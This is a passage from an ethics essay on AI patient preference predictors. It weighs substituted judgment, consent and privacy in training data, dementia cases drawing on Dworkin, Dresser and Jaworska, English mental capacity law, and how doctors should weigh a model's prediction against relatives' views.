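*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026), which considers similar tools for children, divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that other people should make the same decision for her. Schwan, another critic of the P4, asked whether the model should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values and fundamental commitments. The two choices can differ because of irrational fear, weak will or a passing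 emotion.

Earp and colleagues favor the person's values. But their example, a patient terrified of needles, is an easy case. An unconscious patient won't feel the fear, so the reason for refusing is gone and the reasons for treatment remain.

The case would be harder if the stroke patient had always dreaded dependence on machines but had also often said that she wanted to see her grandchildren grow up. A developer would have to decide whether to treat her dread as one of her values or as an obstacle to them, and that decision would determine whether the model predicted that she would refuse treatment or accept it. If she were awake and competent, nobody would have to classify her reasons, because her doctors would have to accept her refusal either way. Predicting values therefore gives other people more influence over her treatment than they would have if she could speak.

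Predicting her actual choice raises a different problem, because that choice may rest on a false belief, as many of the Swiss answers about resuscitation probably did. Meier and colleagues found that, compared with respondents who correctly put a 70-year-old's chance of survival at 25% or less, those who put it at 51–75% were 23 percentage points less likely to refuse resuscitation, and those who put it above 75% were 22 points less likely. Respondents who guessed 26–50% showed no statistically significant difference.

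These figures don't prove that the false belief caused the wish for resuscitation, since people who want it may prefer to believe that it works. But Meier and colleagues also cite studies in which patients learned the odds before stating a preference, and most of those patients declined resuscitation.

Suppose a woman would want resuscitation only if she had at least a 30% chance of leaving hospital alive. She believes the chance is 60%, so she ticks "yes" on a survey. The actual chance is below 8%. A model that predicts her stated choice should predict "yes", while a model that combines her values with the facts should predict "no".

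The second prediction is the better guide to her treatment because it corrects her mistaken figure but keeps her own standard for what makes resuscitation worthwhile. Setting aside her dread of machines would be different, because someone else would have to judge which of her motives counted. The same distinction applies in informed consent, where doctors must tell patients the odds but needn't approve of their reasons. So a P4 should predict the choice the patient would make if correctly informed, and alert her doctors when this differs from what she said.

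A prediction can be conditional on the patient's chance of survival. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposed "resuscitation decision algorithm" that would show users how often similar people choose resuscitation when the chance of surviving to discharge is above 30%. A doctor could then check whether the patient's actual prognosis meets that condition.

### Does consent restore authorship?

The patient could give a P4 some of her own authority while she is still well. How much authority it has would depend on what she does.

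| What the patient has done | What she has decided |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, so the prediction is only evidence |
| Allowed developers to use her data | Who may use the data, and for what |
| Asked her doctors to follow the P4 | How they will choose her treatment |
| Approved or corrected a prediction about a particular situation | Which treatment she will get in that situation |

Asking doctors to follow a P4 resembles appointing a surrogate. In both cases, the patient chooses how her treatment will be decided, not the treatment itself. Neither choice passes Annoni's test of specific consent, but few people think that appointing a daughter as surrogate ignores a patient's autonomy. To make an informed request for a P4, the patient would need to know how often it is wrong, especially about people with unusual wishes.

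Permission to use data authorises much less. A woman who lets a hospital analyse her emails has made a decision about her privacy, but she may not have thought about dialysis. Her doctors would be reading far too much into the data consent form if they treated the resulting prediction as something she had authorised.

### Permission to use the record

In their original proposal, Earp and colleagues say developers should ideally get the patient's permission to use her data, or otherwise her surrogate's. Patients could also exclude material, such as social media posts more than a decade old that no longer reflect who they are. This suggests asking about each kind of data separately, because someone may be happy to share her medical records but not her emails.

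Berger, one of the P4's critics, asks who should have access to a patient's private messages, and whether the wish to personalise her care justifies searching so deeply through her digital life. Earp and colleagues reply that the right to privacy includes the right to share one's data, and that a hospital could keep the data in the building by running an open-source model on its own computers. This would protect the patient from outside companies, but relatives or hospital staff might still learn things she had kept from them. Her emails also contain other people's secrets, such as a friend's account of his own illness, and those people have not agreed to help train a model of her.

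Even data used with permission may give a false picture of the person. Several critics object that people present a curated version of their lives on social media, or hold back because they fear being judged. Earp and colleagues answer that some people find it easier to be themselves online. They cite research in which Facebook users who felt more able to express their "true self" on the site posted more often and shared more personal and emotional material. They suggest that such patterns might help identify people whose posts are more authentic.

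Research that relied on people's own sense of whether they were being themselves online is weak support for using their posts to predict treatment choices. Somebody can be sincere online without writing anything relevant to dialysis. Even a sincere post isn't a decision. A man who writes "I'd rather die than end up like that" after watching a film may mean it, but he is talking to his friends about a film. If he had known his doctors would act on the sentence, he might have written it more carefully or not at all.

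### A directive drafted by a model

A predicted choice comes closest to being the person's own when the person checks it while they still can. Ballantyne and Style suggested that a P4 could "auto-fill" an advance directive, which the person could then edit and approve, with their family's help if they wished. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, two critical-care doctors, propose a P4-assisted living will in *Beyond presumed autonomy*. People would formally consent to the P4 while they had capacity, then confirm that the living will matched their values as these changed. The two doctors agree with Annoni that current P4 proposals fail to respect autonomy, and warn that handing a patient's autonomy to a model without checks would probably be a form of "AI paternalism".

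A directive that someone has read, understood and signed is hers even if a machine wrote the first draft, just as a will is hers if a lawyer wrote it. But it is hard to make sure that she has really considered it. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI tools for planning care could nudge people towards certain treatments or ways of describing their values, oversimplify hard trade-offs and give patients false information that they believe. Someone given 40 pre-filled answers may also approve them all just to finish quickly.

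The Singapore participants readily agreed with the agent, which suggests that this risk is real. Developers could ask people for their own answers first and include in the draft the best reasons for choosing differently. A doctor could also ask the person to explain the most serious choices in her own words. Funer and Hempeler see a role for predictions as prompts that people could accept, change or reject. A P4 used in this way might encourage the deliberation that Daus fears it would replace.

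A corrected draft still covers only the situations it mentions. If the stroke patient had approved a prediction about cancer treatment but had never seen one about dialysis, her approval would be evidence that the P4 predicts her choices fairly well, but she would not have made a decision about dialysis.

### People who don't want a prediction

Some patients may not want anyone to predict their choices. Earp and colleagues credit Mainz with the argument that people have preferences about how others decide for them, including how others find out what they want. A patient might want the treatment a P4 would recommend but object to her doctors consulting one.

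Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 people whether they would want a predictor to help with decisions if a car accident left them incapacitated. Refolo and colleagues report that 78.9% supported its use and 15.2% opposed it. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour. The larger survey was published in 2016, so it concerned a population predictor, and people may feel differently about a model that uses their emails.

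In a group of 1,000 patients with the same proportions, up to about 150 would have a predictor used against their wishes if hospitals used one unless someone had objected in advance. If hospitals required permission in advance, and people gave it as rarely as they write directives, most of the roughly 790 who wanted a predictor would go without. Doctors could avoid much of this problem by asking patients at a routine appointment whether they want one, since answering one question takes far less effort than writing a directive.

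Asking also avoids a circular solution. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to predict how patients would want decisions made, as well as which treatment they would prefer. But developers couldn't use a P4 to find out whether the stroke patient would object to one, because they would have to build a model of her first.

### Modelling someone who never agreed

Many patients will no longer be able to give permission when asked. Earp and colleagues open their 2024 paper with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want artificial nutrition to continue. When a patient has given no permission, Earp and colleagues would let a surrogate give it on the patient's behalf or limit the model to public material such as blog posts.

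Neither option works well for S. Her husband and parents may disagree about the model too, and whoever hands over her messages could influence its prediction by leaving some out. Limiting the model to public posts would protect her privacy better, but such posts are among the least reliable kinds of data.

There is still a good case for sometimes building such a model. Relatives already look through a patient's letters for clues, and doctors read her medical history, because she has an interest in getting the treatment she would have wanted. Banning models of people who never agreed to one would exclude most of the people a P4 is meant to help, those who didn't plan ahead. But a model of S is more intrusive than a search of her letters. A search for remarks about illness finds only what she wrote on the subject, while a digital twin can be asked about anything, including her marriage.

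These considerations support using a model without permission only under strict limits. Developers should include only material relevant to the decision, let both sides of the family see that material, restrict the model to questions about treatment and delete it afterwards. If S had ever told her family or doctors that she didn't want anyone to model her, they should respect that refusal however accurate the model might be, because it would be a choice she had actually made.

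## What if the patient now seems to want something else?

The stroke patient is unconscious, so nothing she does now can contradict a prediction. Many other incapacitated patients are awake. For example, a retired professor with Alzheimer's disease might no longer understand what pneumonia is, but still eat well, hum along to the radio and brighten when her son visits. Ten years ago she told friends that she would rather die than live with dementia. A P4 built from her record would probably predict that she would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia. Even if she would have given that answer ten years ago, her son might hesitate to act on it.

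Doctors usually follow a directive if there is one, use substituted judgment if there isn't, and fall back on the patient's best interests if they can't do either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, directives and substituted judgment work best in the cases the law first developed them for, such as permanent unconsciousness, where the patient has no present interests that could conflict with her earlier ones. Dementia often creates such a conflict.

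The philosophical debate centres on Margo, a real woman whose story Carter (2022) retells in *Advance Directives*. Andrew Firlik met her when he was a medical student. She had Alzheimer's disease, painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no particular order. Firlik thought her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He argued that doctors should follow it.

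### Dworkin's case for the earlier self

Dworkin had already set out part of his argument in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). He argues that we respect people's choices, even ones that are bad for them, because autonomy lets people shape their lives around their own values. He rejects the explanation that people know their own interests best, because we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. That explanation would also give old directives little weight, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. Someone with serious dementia can no longer shape her life around her values, so in his view her present requests have no claim to respect as autonomous choices. The decisions she made while competent still have that claim, and Dworkin calls her right to have them followed precedent autonomy.

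Dworkin tests this idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing. An accident leaves the man deranged, and he demands a transfusion that would appal him once he recovered. Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate the man's autonomy. But if the man were competent and found that he wanted to live, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if he would regret it the next day.

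These two cases show that future regret alone doesn't justify refusing a request. They don't show that incapacity alone does, because the deranged man both lacks capacity and will regret the transfusion. Margo will never recover, so she won't come to regret being alive. Dworkin replies that the man's regret matters only because it confirms that he hadn't changed his mind while he was competent, but the regret may also be what makes the example persuasive.

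*Life's Dominion* adds an argument about Margo's own good. People have experiential interests in enjoying themselves, and critical interests in what they value coming about, whether or not they experience it. If a sailor wants his boat preserved after his death, someone who looks after it does so for his sake. Margo's experiential interests favour treatment. But Dworkin thinks that she still has a critical interest in not ending her life in a state she considered degrading, even though she no longer understands it, and that this interest matters more.

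Dworkin's argument is most convincing when a patient foresaw that she might be happy with dementia and refused treatment anyway, and hardest to accept when a patient begs to live. He admitted that many people would be outraged if doctors withheld treatment from her, and that doctors might be unable to refuse her or might have other good reasons to treat her. He insisted only that treating her would violate her autonomy.

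Dworkin's argument supports an AI proxy less than it first seems to. He says precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision about the circumstances the patient is now in. In one court case he mentions, a family won permission to end a man's treatment by arguing that the man had loved physical activity and was no longer capable of it. Dworkin counts this only as evidence about the man's best interests. A P4's inference from the professor's emails would be the same kind of evidence. It might help identify her critical interests, but it couldn't show that she had decided to refuse antibiotics.

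### Dresser's case for the present patient

The law professor Rebecca Dresser thinks decisions should focus on the patient's present interests. In 1986, she argued that a decision can affect only the present and future, so it is too late to satisfy interests the patient no longer has. Dworkin replies that critical interests, like the sailor's, can outlast a person's awareness of them. Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia leaves a different person, over whom the earlier one has no authority. This is the least convincing part of her case, because it would mean that someone who saves for her own care in dementia is saving for a stranger.

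Dresser makes a more practical argument in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018). People often overestimate how much an illness or injury would reduce their well-being, and many patients with dementia adapt to a life they once dreaded, so their directives may rest on a mistake. She wants families and doctors to consider how each option would affect the patient now, and to reject those that would cause pain or distress. She doesn't reject directives altogether. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

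The argument about mistaken forecasts applies only to people who refused treatment because they expected to be miserable. The professor may have known that she could be content, but hated the thought of her son remembering her that way. In that case she made no factual mistake. To justify treating the professor, Dresser would also have to show that the professor's present well-being matters more than her earlier wish not to be remembered that way.

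A model trained on healthy people's answers would reproduce these mistaken forecasts, but it could still be useful if it identified the patient's reasons. The professor's evident contentment is a reason to set the prediction aside if she dreaded dementia because she expected to suffer, but a much weaker one if she cared about her son's memories of her. A prediction without reasons would not show which case applies. The model would also need information about how she is now, which only people who spend time with her can provide.

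### Jaworska's case for what patients still value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's premise that patients with dementia can no longer be autonomous or form critical interests. She separates the ability to hold values from the ability to work out how to act on them, whereas Dworkin treats the two as one. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be convinced that helping others is good but too forgetful to plan how to do it. Jaworska thinks the woman's values should still guide her care, and her surrogate should help her act on them.

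As Carter explains, Jaworska distinguishes values from mere desires in three ways. People think their values are correct, tie their self-worth to them, and care about them for more than the experience they bring. A man who asks for ice cream probably just wants the taste. If he insists on helping lay the table and is ashamed when he drops a plate, he seems to value being useful.

Carter suggests that Dworkin could dismiss such values as not genuine, much as we might discount what people say while on a hallucinogenic drug. But a drug wears off, and the person can then disown what she said. Carter also points out that healthy people abandon commitments that once seemed central to who they were, and we don't hold them to the old ones.

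Jaworska's view works best for patients who can still show what matters to them. It gives less guidance in the late stages, when carers may be unable to tell whether a patient values something or only enjoys it, a question that is unclear even for Margo's painting. Jaworska argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that when patients can no longer value anything, their interest in surviving can outweigh their earlier interest in a coherent life story, because a period of senility at the end does only limited damage to an otherwise successful life. But some people care far more about how their lives end than this argument suggests.

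On this view, an AI proxy should help carers find the option that best serves the patient's current values. For example, a patient who loves having her family around may not realise that treatment in a distant hospital would keep her from them for weeks. Her record could help carers understand what she means when she says she wants to go home, but it could also lead them to mistake everything she says for her old opinions. None of the AI studies described so far tested whether a model can identify what a person with dementia values now.

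### What the law requires

Except where there is a binding refusal, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone in England and Wales deciding for a patient who lacks capacity to act in her best interests and involve her as far as is practicable. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she had capacity. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, this is not substituted judgment, and no factor automatically outweighs the others. A P4's prediction could therefore be evidence about the professor's beliefs, but her present contentment would count too.

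A valid advance refusal that applies to the treatment has the same force as a refusal by a competent patient. Doctors must follow it regardless of the patient's best interests, as Mr Justice Poole explained in *Re AB* (2025). If it covers life-sustaining treatment, the patient must have put it in writing and signed it in front of a witness. A prediction can meet these conditions only if the patient adopts it as her own while she has capacity.

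A refusal loses its validity if the person later does something "clearly inconsistent" with it. The court considered this in *Re PW (Jehovah's Witness)* (Poole, 2021), the case of an 80-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who was severely anaemic because of a stomach tumour. In 2001 she had signed a refusal of other people's blood in all circumstances. When a geriatrician asked whether she would accept a transfusion to save her life, she said she would, "if it was clean blood". When he returned half an hour after the interview, she refused, saying she had made her peace with Jehovah.

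The geriatrician first concluded that she was, on balance, capable of refusing. After reflection he changed his mind, because her second set of answers seemed formulaic while the first had shown some thought. The hospital argued that her agreement was clearly inconsistent with the directive. According to Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah's Witnesses, blood transfusions and capacity*, the Official Solicitor, acting for her, replied that she had attended meetings until very recently and had never withdrawn her refusal. The judge, who heard the case by telephone overnight, ruled that she lacked capacity, that the directive was not valid and that a transfusion was in her best interests.

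Dworkin would probably have objected, because the hospital was using words the patient spoke without capacity against a decision she had made when she had capacity. The case also shows how a patient's words can appear to confirm a prediction. A P4 would almost certainly have predicted that she would refuse, and she did refuse, half an hour after agreeing. But the doctor thought she was reciting reasons she no longer held.

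The United Nations disability convention takes a different approach. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities calls on countries to replace systems in which others decide for disabled people with ones that support them in making their own decisions. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows that the committee was still pressing individual countries to do so in 2025. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee would have decisions follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's best interests.

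A P4 may not be ideal for finding that interpretation. The legal scholar Paul Skowron argues that "best" should not be taken to mean simply the most accurate. The phrase also doesn't settle whether Margo's earlier will or her present preferences should prevail. The committee's partial answer is that people should decide for themselves when a directive takes effect and when it stops, and write this into the document.

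### Do tools for supporting patients work?

In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler argue that developers should put more effort into helping people state their own wishes. Most of the tools they describe are for planning ahead while people still have capacity. For people whose capacity is already reduced, they suggest visual aids, simple language, and breaking decisions into smaller questions, possibly with relatives' help. A language model can reword medical information for a particular reader within seconds.

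Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them decide have failed. A person who can remember the relevant information only briefly may still have capacity. If a clear explanation with pictures allowed the professor to weigh up the treatment for ten minutes, she might be able to make the decision herself.

The evidence for these tools is mixed. Funer and Hempeler cite a review that found high satisfaction, better knowledge and communication, and more completed documents with web-based planning programmes. Another review found American planning apps "limited in both quality and scope". These results mostly concern planning in advance, and Funer and Hempeler report no trial testing whether a digital tool helps people with dementia understand a treatment decision or leads to care that suits them better.

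Planning tools could still prevent some conflicts. The *Dementia Values and Priorities Tool*, from the campaign group Compassion & Choices, has users answer questions about changes that are common as dementia progresses and produces a document to attach to a directive. Any such tool should also include a question about whether doctors should follow the document if the person later seems happy or asks for treatment.

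### When should assent or resistance stop a prediction?

If the patient can make the decision with help, doctors should follow her choice and ignore the prediction. If she can't, it matters what they would use the prediction to justify.

Doctors should not rely on a prediction alone to withhold simple, effective treatment from a patient who seems content and accepts it. The professor never made a decision that precedent autonomy would protect. Her critical interests might still favour refusal, but doctors would need to be confident that the model had identified those interests correctly and that they outweighed the life she was enjoying. She may die if doctors withhold antibiotics by mistake, whereas if they give them by mistake, they can reconsider at the next infection.

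A signed refusal is different because it may legally bind doctors. If the patient's behaviour since signing it casts doubt on its validity, a model of her earlier views can't resolve that doubt. In England and Wales, doctors can continue life-sustaining treatment while a court decides.

Resistance is harder to interpret than contentment. A patient who pulls out a drip may be refusing treatment, in pain or frightened of the nurse. Her carers should find out which it is, and try tablets, a carer she knows or another time of day. The law permits force only when it is necessary to prevent harm and proportionate to the risk. A prediction that she would have wanted treatment is a reason to keep looking for a way to give it that she will tolerate, but it can't justify holding her down for dialysis three times a week.

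If there is time to wait, carers should ask on several days, in neutral words, and write down what the patient does as well as what she says. Steady enjoyment of daily life, or distress every time treatment begins, is better evidence than one answer or one bad afternoon.

Developers may also want to question or record a person with dementia to keep her P4 current. English law on research has a suitable rule. If a participant who lacks capacity appears to object to something, researchers must stop doing it unless it is meant to protect her from harm or relieve pain. Updating a model serves neither purpose, so the session should end if she pushes the tablet away.

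## When should relatives and clinicians overrule a model?

Suppose the stroke patient's daughter believes her mother would have wanted dialysis, but a P4 predicts she would have refused it. Whether to follow the daughter or the P4 depends partly on what patients want, and many don't want even their own stated wishes to be binding.

In *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000) used data from five American teaching hospitals, where patients had said whether they wanted resuscitation and who should decide if they became incapacitated. Of 513 older patients, 70.8% would rather have their family and doctor decide than have their own stated preference followed, as would 78.0% of 646 seriously ill patients. Patients who didn't want resuscitation were more likely to leave the decision to others. So even if a P4 correctly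 predicts that a patient would refuse treatment, she may not want doctors to act on that refusal over her family's objections.

The study grouped families and doctors together, so it can't show whom patients would trust if the two disagreed. In *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), 91% of patients wanted to include relatives in future discussions of their care, while 36% wanted to include doctors. But in *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*, by Wendler, Wesley and colleagues, 33.9% of patients who had not appointed a surrogate preferred that doctors decide, as did even 21.8% of those who had. These results come from the survey of 1,169 patients that also found wide support for population predictors.

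Patients who preferred relatives most often explained that their relatives knew what they would want. Studies of surrogates' accuracy show that this belief is often wrong. A woman who chose her daughter for this reason might want her daughter to heed a more accurate model's prediction, but a woman who simply wanted her family to decide might not.

The same survey asked respondents how they would want doctors to use a population predictor:

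| Preferred use of the prediction | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Give it to the family or appointed surrogate, who then decides | 54.1% |
| Follow it unless the family or surrogate disagrees | 17.7% |
| Follow it even if the family or surrogate disagrees | 7.1% |
| Don't use it | 15.2% |

More than nine in ten supporters of a predictor wanted their family or surrogate to make the final decision. Support may be weaker than the survey figures suggest, because about a sixth of respondents skipped the question and 45% had initially said a predictor sounded like a bad idea.

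### What surrogates and doctors think

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Most supported a population predictor if it would make surrogates more accurate, but 24 said the surrogate should decide whether to use it. They argued that surrogates are responsible for these decisions and should therefore have the authority to choose how to make them.

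Surrogates and patients may disagree more about whether relatives may refuse to look at a prediction than about who makes the final decision. That would be a narrower disagreement than the fundamental one Howard and colleagues see. In the survey, most patients would also let their family make the final decision. But when asked to suppose that a predictor might improve their chances of getting the treatment they wanted, 55% wanted their family to receive the prediction, and only 17% wanted to use whichever approach the family preferred.

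Five of the 26 surrogates saw no need for a predictor because they believed they already knew what the patient wanted. Some of them may have been right, but surrogates' confidence doesn't reliably indicate their accuracy. If using a predictor is optional, the surrogates who are most confident in a mistaken judgment may not use it. Five surrogates also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny patients expensive care. This concern is reasonable, because Refolo and colleagues found that some supporters see lower healthcare costs as an advantage of predictors.

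The 400 German doctors surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* were hesitant about AI predictions but didn't reject them. When asked about possible benefits, 122 mentioned faster decisions and 88 mentioned objectivity or less bias. The most common fear, raised by 146, was that decisions would become less human. Fifty-five worried that doctors, especially inexperienced ones, would rely too much on the software, and 46 worried about wrong predictions. One feared that the software would discriminate against disabled people. The doctors were reacting to a short description of imaginary software, so their views might change after using a real predictor.

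### Would a prediction make the decision easier?

Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, examined 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates, who had made decisions for someone else. At least a third of them suffered emotionally, most often from stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had decided correctly, according to Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*. These effects can last for months or years, according to HealthDay's *proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden*. But nine of the studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped the patient.

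Some of this distress could simply be grief. But the better studies in the review found more post-traumatic stress among bereaved relatives who had acted as surrogates than among those who hadn't, according to Pallimed's *The trauma of surrogacy* (2011), a clinician's commentary. People who had never wanted the role seemed to suffer most.

Surrogates tend to suffer less when they know what the patient wanted, which is the main reason to expect a predictor to help them. Howard and colleagues interviewed a woman who was deciding for her husband of more than 60 years, and she thought a predictor might reassure surrogates that they were "not alone in this mess". But if the stroke patient had written "no dialysis", her daughter could feel that she was carrying out her mother's decision, whereas a predicted 70% chance that her mother would refuse leaves her to worry about the 30% chance that her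 mother would accept.

A prediction could also add to a surrogate's distress. If the daughter chose dialysis against the model's prediction and her mother suffered for months, she might blame herself for ignoring it. Howard and colleagues warn that predictors could undermine the confidence that protects some surrogates from distress. They also describe a trial in which support meetings for relatives of critically ill patients did not reduce anxiety or depression and may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress. A trial of a predictor should therefore measure surrogates' distress months later and report results separately for those who went against the prediction.

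The Pallimed commentary argues that doctors add to relatives' guilt by asking "What do you want us to do?" when they could recommend a course of action. Whether or not the hospital has a predictor, a clear recommendation may be a simpler way to help a daughter feel less responsible for her mother's death.

### Effects on families and doctors

Several critics worry about how a P4 would affect the relationships around the patient. Earp and colleagues answer some of these objections in their 2026 paper. Rahimzadeh suggests that relatives who disagree with a P4 may feel they have to prove their case. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues add that families struggling with a difficult choice may find a direct, numerical answer hard to resist.

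Earp and colleagues reply that doctors already expect families to give reasons when they disagree about treatment, and that families who don't want to argue with a P4 can choose not to consider its prediction. But if the patient is known to have wanted a P4, they say the default should be to use it. They also want hospitals to explain to families that the prediction is only one source of evidence.

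The first reply is only partly convincing. A daughter can question a doctor and sometimes change the doctor's mind, but she may not know how to challenge a probability calculated from thousands of messages. Opting out may not relieve the pressure, because doctors could wonder why she didn't want to know. Hospitals could reduce the pressure by asking for her view and her reasons before showing her the prediction, which would also keep it from influencing her judgment.

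Earp and colleagues think that disagreement with the model might help relatives notice that their own feelings or financial interests are affecting their decision. They add that a P4 could support adult children who have always deferred to a domineering parent and now have to decide for that parent. Both benefits are plausible, but the model might be wrong, so doctors shouldn't treat a relative's disagreement with it as evidence of a selfish motive.

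Riddle also objects that a P4 can reduce errors made under stress only if it removes clinicians from the decision, which would lose their distinctive contribution. Earp and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, since a P4 could still help clinicians decide. They are right, but the benefit would depend on how well doctors recognised when to ignore its prediction.

Mertes worries that patients will speak less openly if doctors record conversations to train a P4. Earp and colleagues answer that doctors would record only with the patient's explicit consent. But a patient might agree to a recording and still hold back something she didn't want her family to learn. Doctors could let her stop the recording at any time.

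### When the model and a relative disagree

How much weight should doctors give a prediction that contradicts the family? Suppose that a model is right about 80% of patients and relatives are right about 68%. Suppose also that half of all patients want the treatment, that the model and the relatives are as accurate for these patients as for the rest, and that their errors are independent. Out of every 100 patients, the results would be:

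| | Relative right | Relative wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 54.4 | 25.6 |
| Model wrong | 13.6 | 6.4 |

The model and the relative would give the same answer for 60.8% of patients, and that answer would be right 89% of the time. They would disagree about the other 39.2%. In those cases, the model would be right 65% of the time and the relative about a third of the time.

If doctors knew nothing else, they would do best to follow the model every time, and they would be right for 80% of patients. They could use the relative's answer to judge how confident to be, but it would never justify choosing differently.

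That changes if some relatives know something the model doesn't. Suppose one relative in five has clear evidence missing from the record, such as a recent conversation about dialysis, and is right 95% of the time. To keep the overall average at 68%, the others must be right about 61% of the time. When a relative with such evidence disagrees with the model, the relative is right 83% of the time. Doctors who followed these relatives, and the model in all other cases, would also be right for 83% of patients, more often than if they always followed the model or always followed relatives.

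This works only if doctors can identify the relatives with good evidence. If they instead followed the 20% of relatives who sounded most certain, and those relatives were no more accurate than average, overall accuracy would fall to about 78%. Doctors should therefore ask the daughter what her mother said, when she said it and whether she was talking about a similar situation. They should also check whether the model already had that information.

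Agreement between a model and a relative is less reassuring when they tend to make the same errors. Marchegiani's Alice, for example, hid her doubts about her church's view of life support from her family, so a model trained on her messages and a relative who remembered their conversations could both be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the model and the relative were both wrong about 15 patients in 100 instead of 6.4, with their overall accuracy unchanged. They would be right only 81% of the time when they agreed. The model would be right 77% of the time when they disagreed, because the relative would make a larger share of the errors they didn't have in common.

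What most patients want also matters. Assume again that the model's and the relative's errors are independent, and that 80% of similar patients would refuse the treatment. If the model predicted acceptance and the relative predicted refusal, the model would be right only 32% of the time. If their predictions were reversed, the model would be right 88% of the time. Doctors should therefore want more evidence before acting on an unusual prediction, unless the model has already taken the majority's preference into account.

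All these figures are for a hypothetical model that is 80% accurate, which nobody has demonstrated for real patients' treatment choices. In the Swiss data on resuscitation, the best model was 70.6% accurate, and partners who gave an answer were about 68% accurate. If their errors were independent, the model would be right in only about 53% of disagreements, which is too close to chance to justify overruling a partner.

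### Who may lawfully decide?

Most US states direct doctors to a surrogate when a patient can't decide, as Shalowitz and colleagues explain. If the patient hasn't appointed one, state law sets out which relatives to ask and in what order. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* notes that in many parts of the world surrogates are expected to follow substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen rather than what they personally prefer. A surrogate's authority to decide therefore doesn't justify ignoring reliable evidence of what the patient wanted.

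Relatives have less power in England and Wales. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an adult can give someone a lasting power of attorney over health decisions, but this covers life-sustaining treatment only if the document explicitly says so. If nobody holds this power and the patient has made no binding refusal, doctors usually decide in her best interests after consulting those close to her. A court can settle serious disputes. So the stroke patient's daughter might have the legal authority to reject a prediction in an American hospital, but only a right to be consulted in an English one.

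A patient in England or Wales can't appoint software to decide for her, because the Act requires an attorney for health decisions to be an individual aged 18 or over. A patient elsewhere would need to check whether local law allows software to hold this role. Shalowitz and colleagues noted that US states have their own laws on how these decisions are made, and that a new method might require legal changes. Earp and colleagues want hospital policies to keep relatives and clinicians responsible for treatment decisions, and they don't propose appointing software.

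### Choosing a rule

For patients who have a surrogate, the best rule at present is to treat a model's prediction as one piece of evidence. Relatives and doctors should set it aside if they have specific evidence that the model lacked, if the record contains a serious mistake, or if nobody has tested the model on similar patients and decisions. The patient's present wishes can also be a reason to overrule it. A daughter's wish to keep her mother alive is not evidence of what her mother wanted, though it may matter if her mother wanted the family to have some leeway. Doctors don't have to provide a treatment that won't work just because a model predicts that the patient would want it.

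Howard and colleagues go further and suggest making the prediction a "soft" default, like the weak default in Rid and Wendler's proposal. This could help a daughter who has no idea what her mother would want, but it would be reasonable only if the model had proved more accurate than relatives on similar decisions.

A model could also break the tie when relatives disagree. For S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose case Earp and colleagues describe, its prediction could support either her husband's view or her parents'. If the two sides were equally reliable and their errors were independent, their opinions would cancel out and doctors could rely on the model. But S may have told her husband one thing and her parents another, which would make her wishes hard for a model to predict too. A clinical ethics service could help the family compare what S told each of them, and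 about 82% of the German doctors already had access to one.

The case for using a model is stronger when a patient has no surrogate, because doctors would otherwise have to guess, and they are probably even less accurate than relatives. But one of the surrogates whom Howard and colleagues interviewed pointed out that if nobody is close to the patient, it may be hard to find enough reliable information to put into the model. A population predictor needs less information, but it would miss most patients with unusual wishes.

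These patients also have no relative to object if a hospital uses a prediction to justify saving money. Someone independent of the treating team should therefore review any prediction that would lead doctors to withhold treatment. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* already requires an independent advocate for most decisions about serious medical treatment when there is no suitable friend or relative to consult, unless the treatment is urgent.

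Finally, a patient could ask her doctors to treat the model's predictions as binding. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues similarly proposed that people use their advance directives to choose between a surrogate and a population predictor. Following a request like this patient's would respect the wishes of the 7% of survey respondents who wanted doctors to follow a prediction even if their family disagreed. The request deserves considerable weight, but in England and Wales it would not make a later prediction a legally binding refusal of treatment.

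Howard and colleagues recommend that patients and surrogates discuss both how decisions should be made and which treatments the patient would want. If they can't agree, the patient can consider appointing someone else. An advance directive that mentions a P4 should therefore state what doctors should do if the surrogate disagrees with the P4, and whether that would change if the surrogate knew something that wasn't in the record.

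## When should an AI agent ask the person it acts for?

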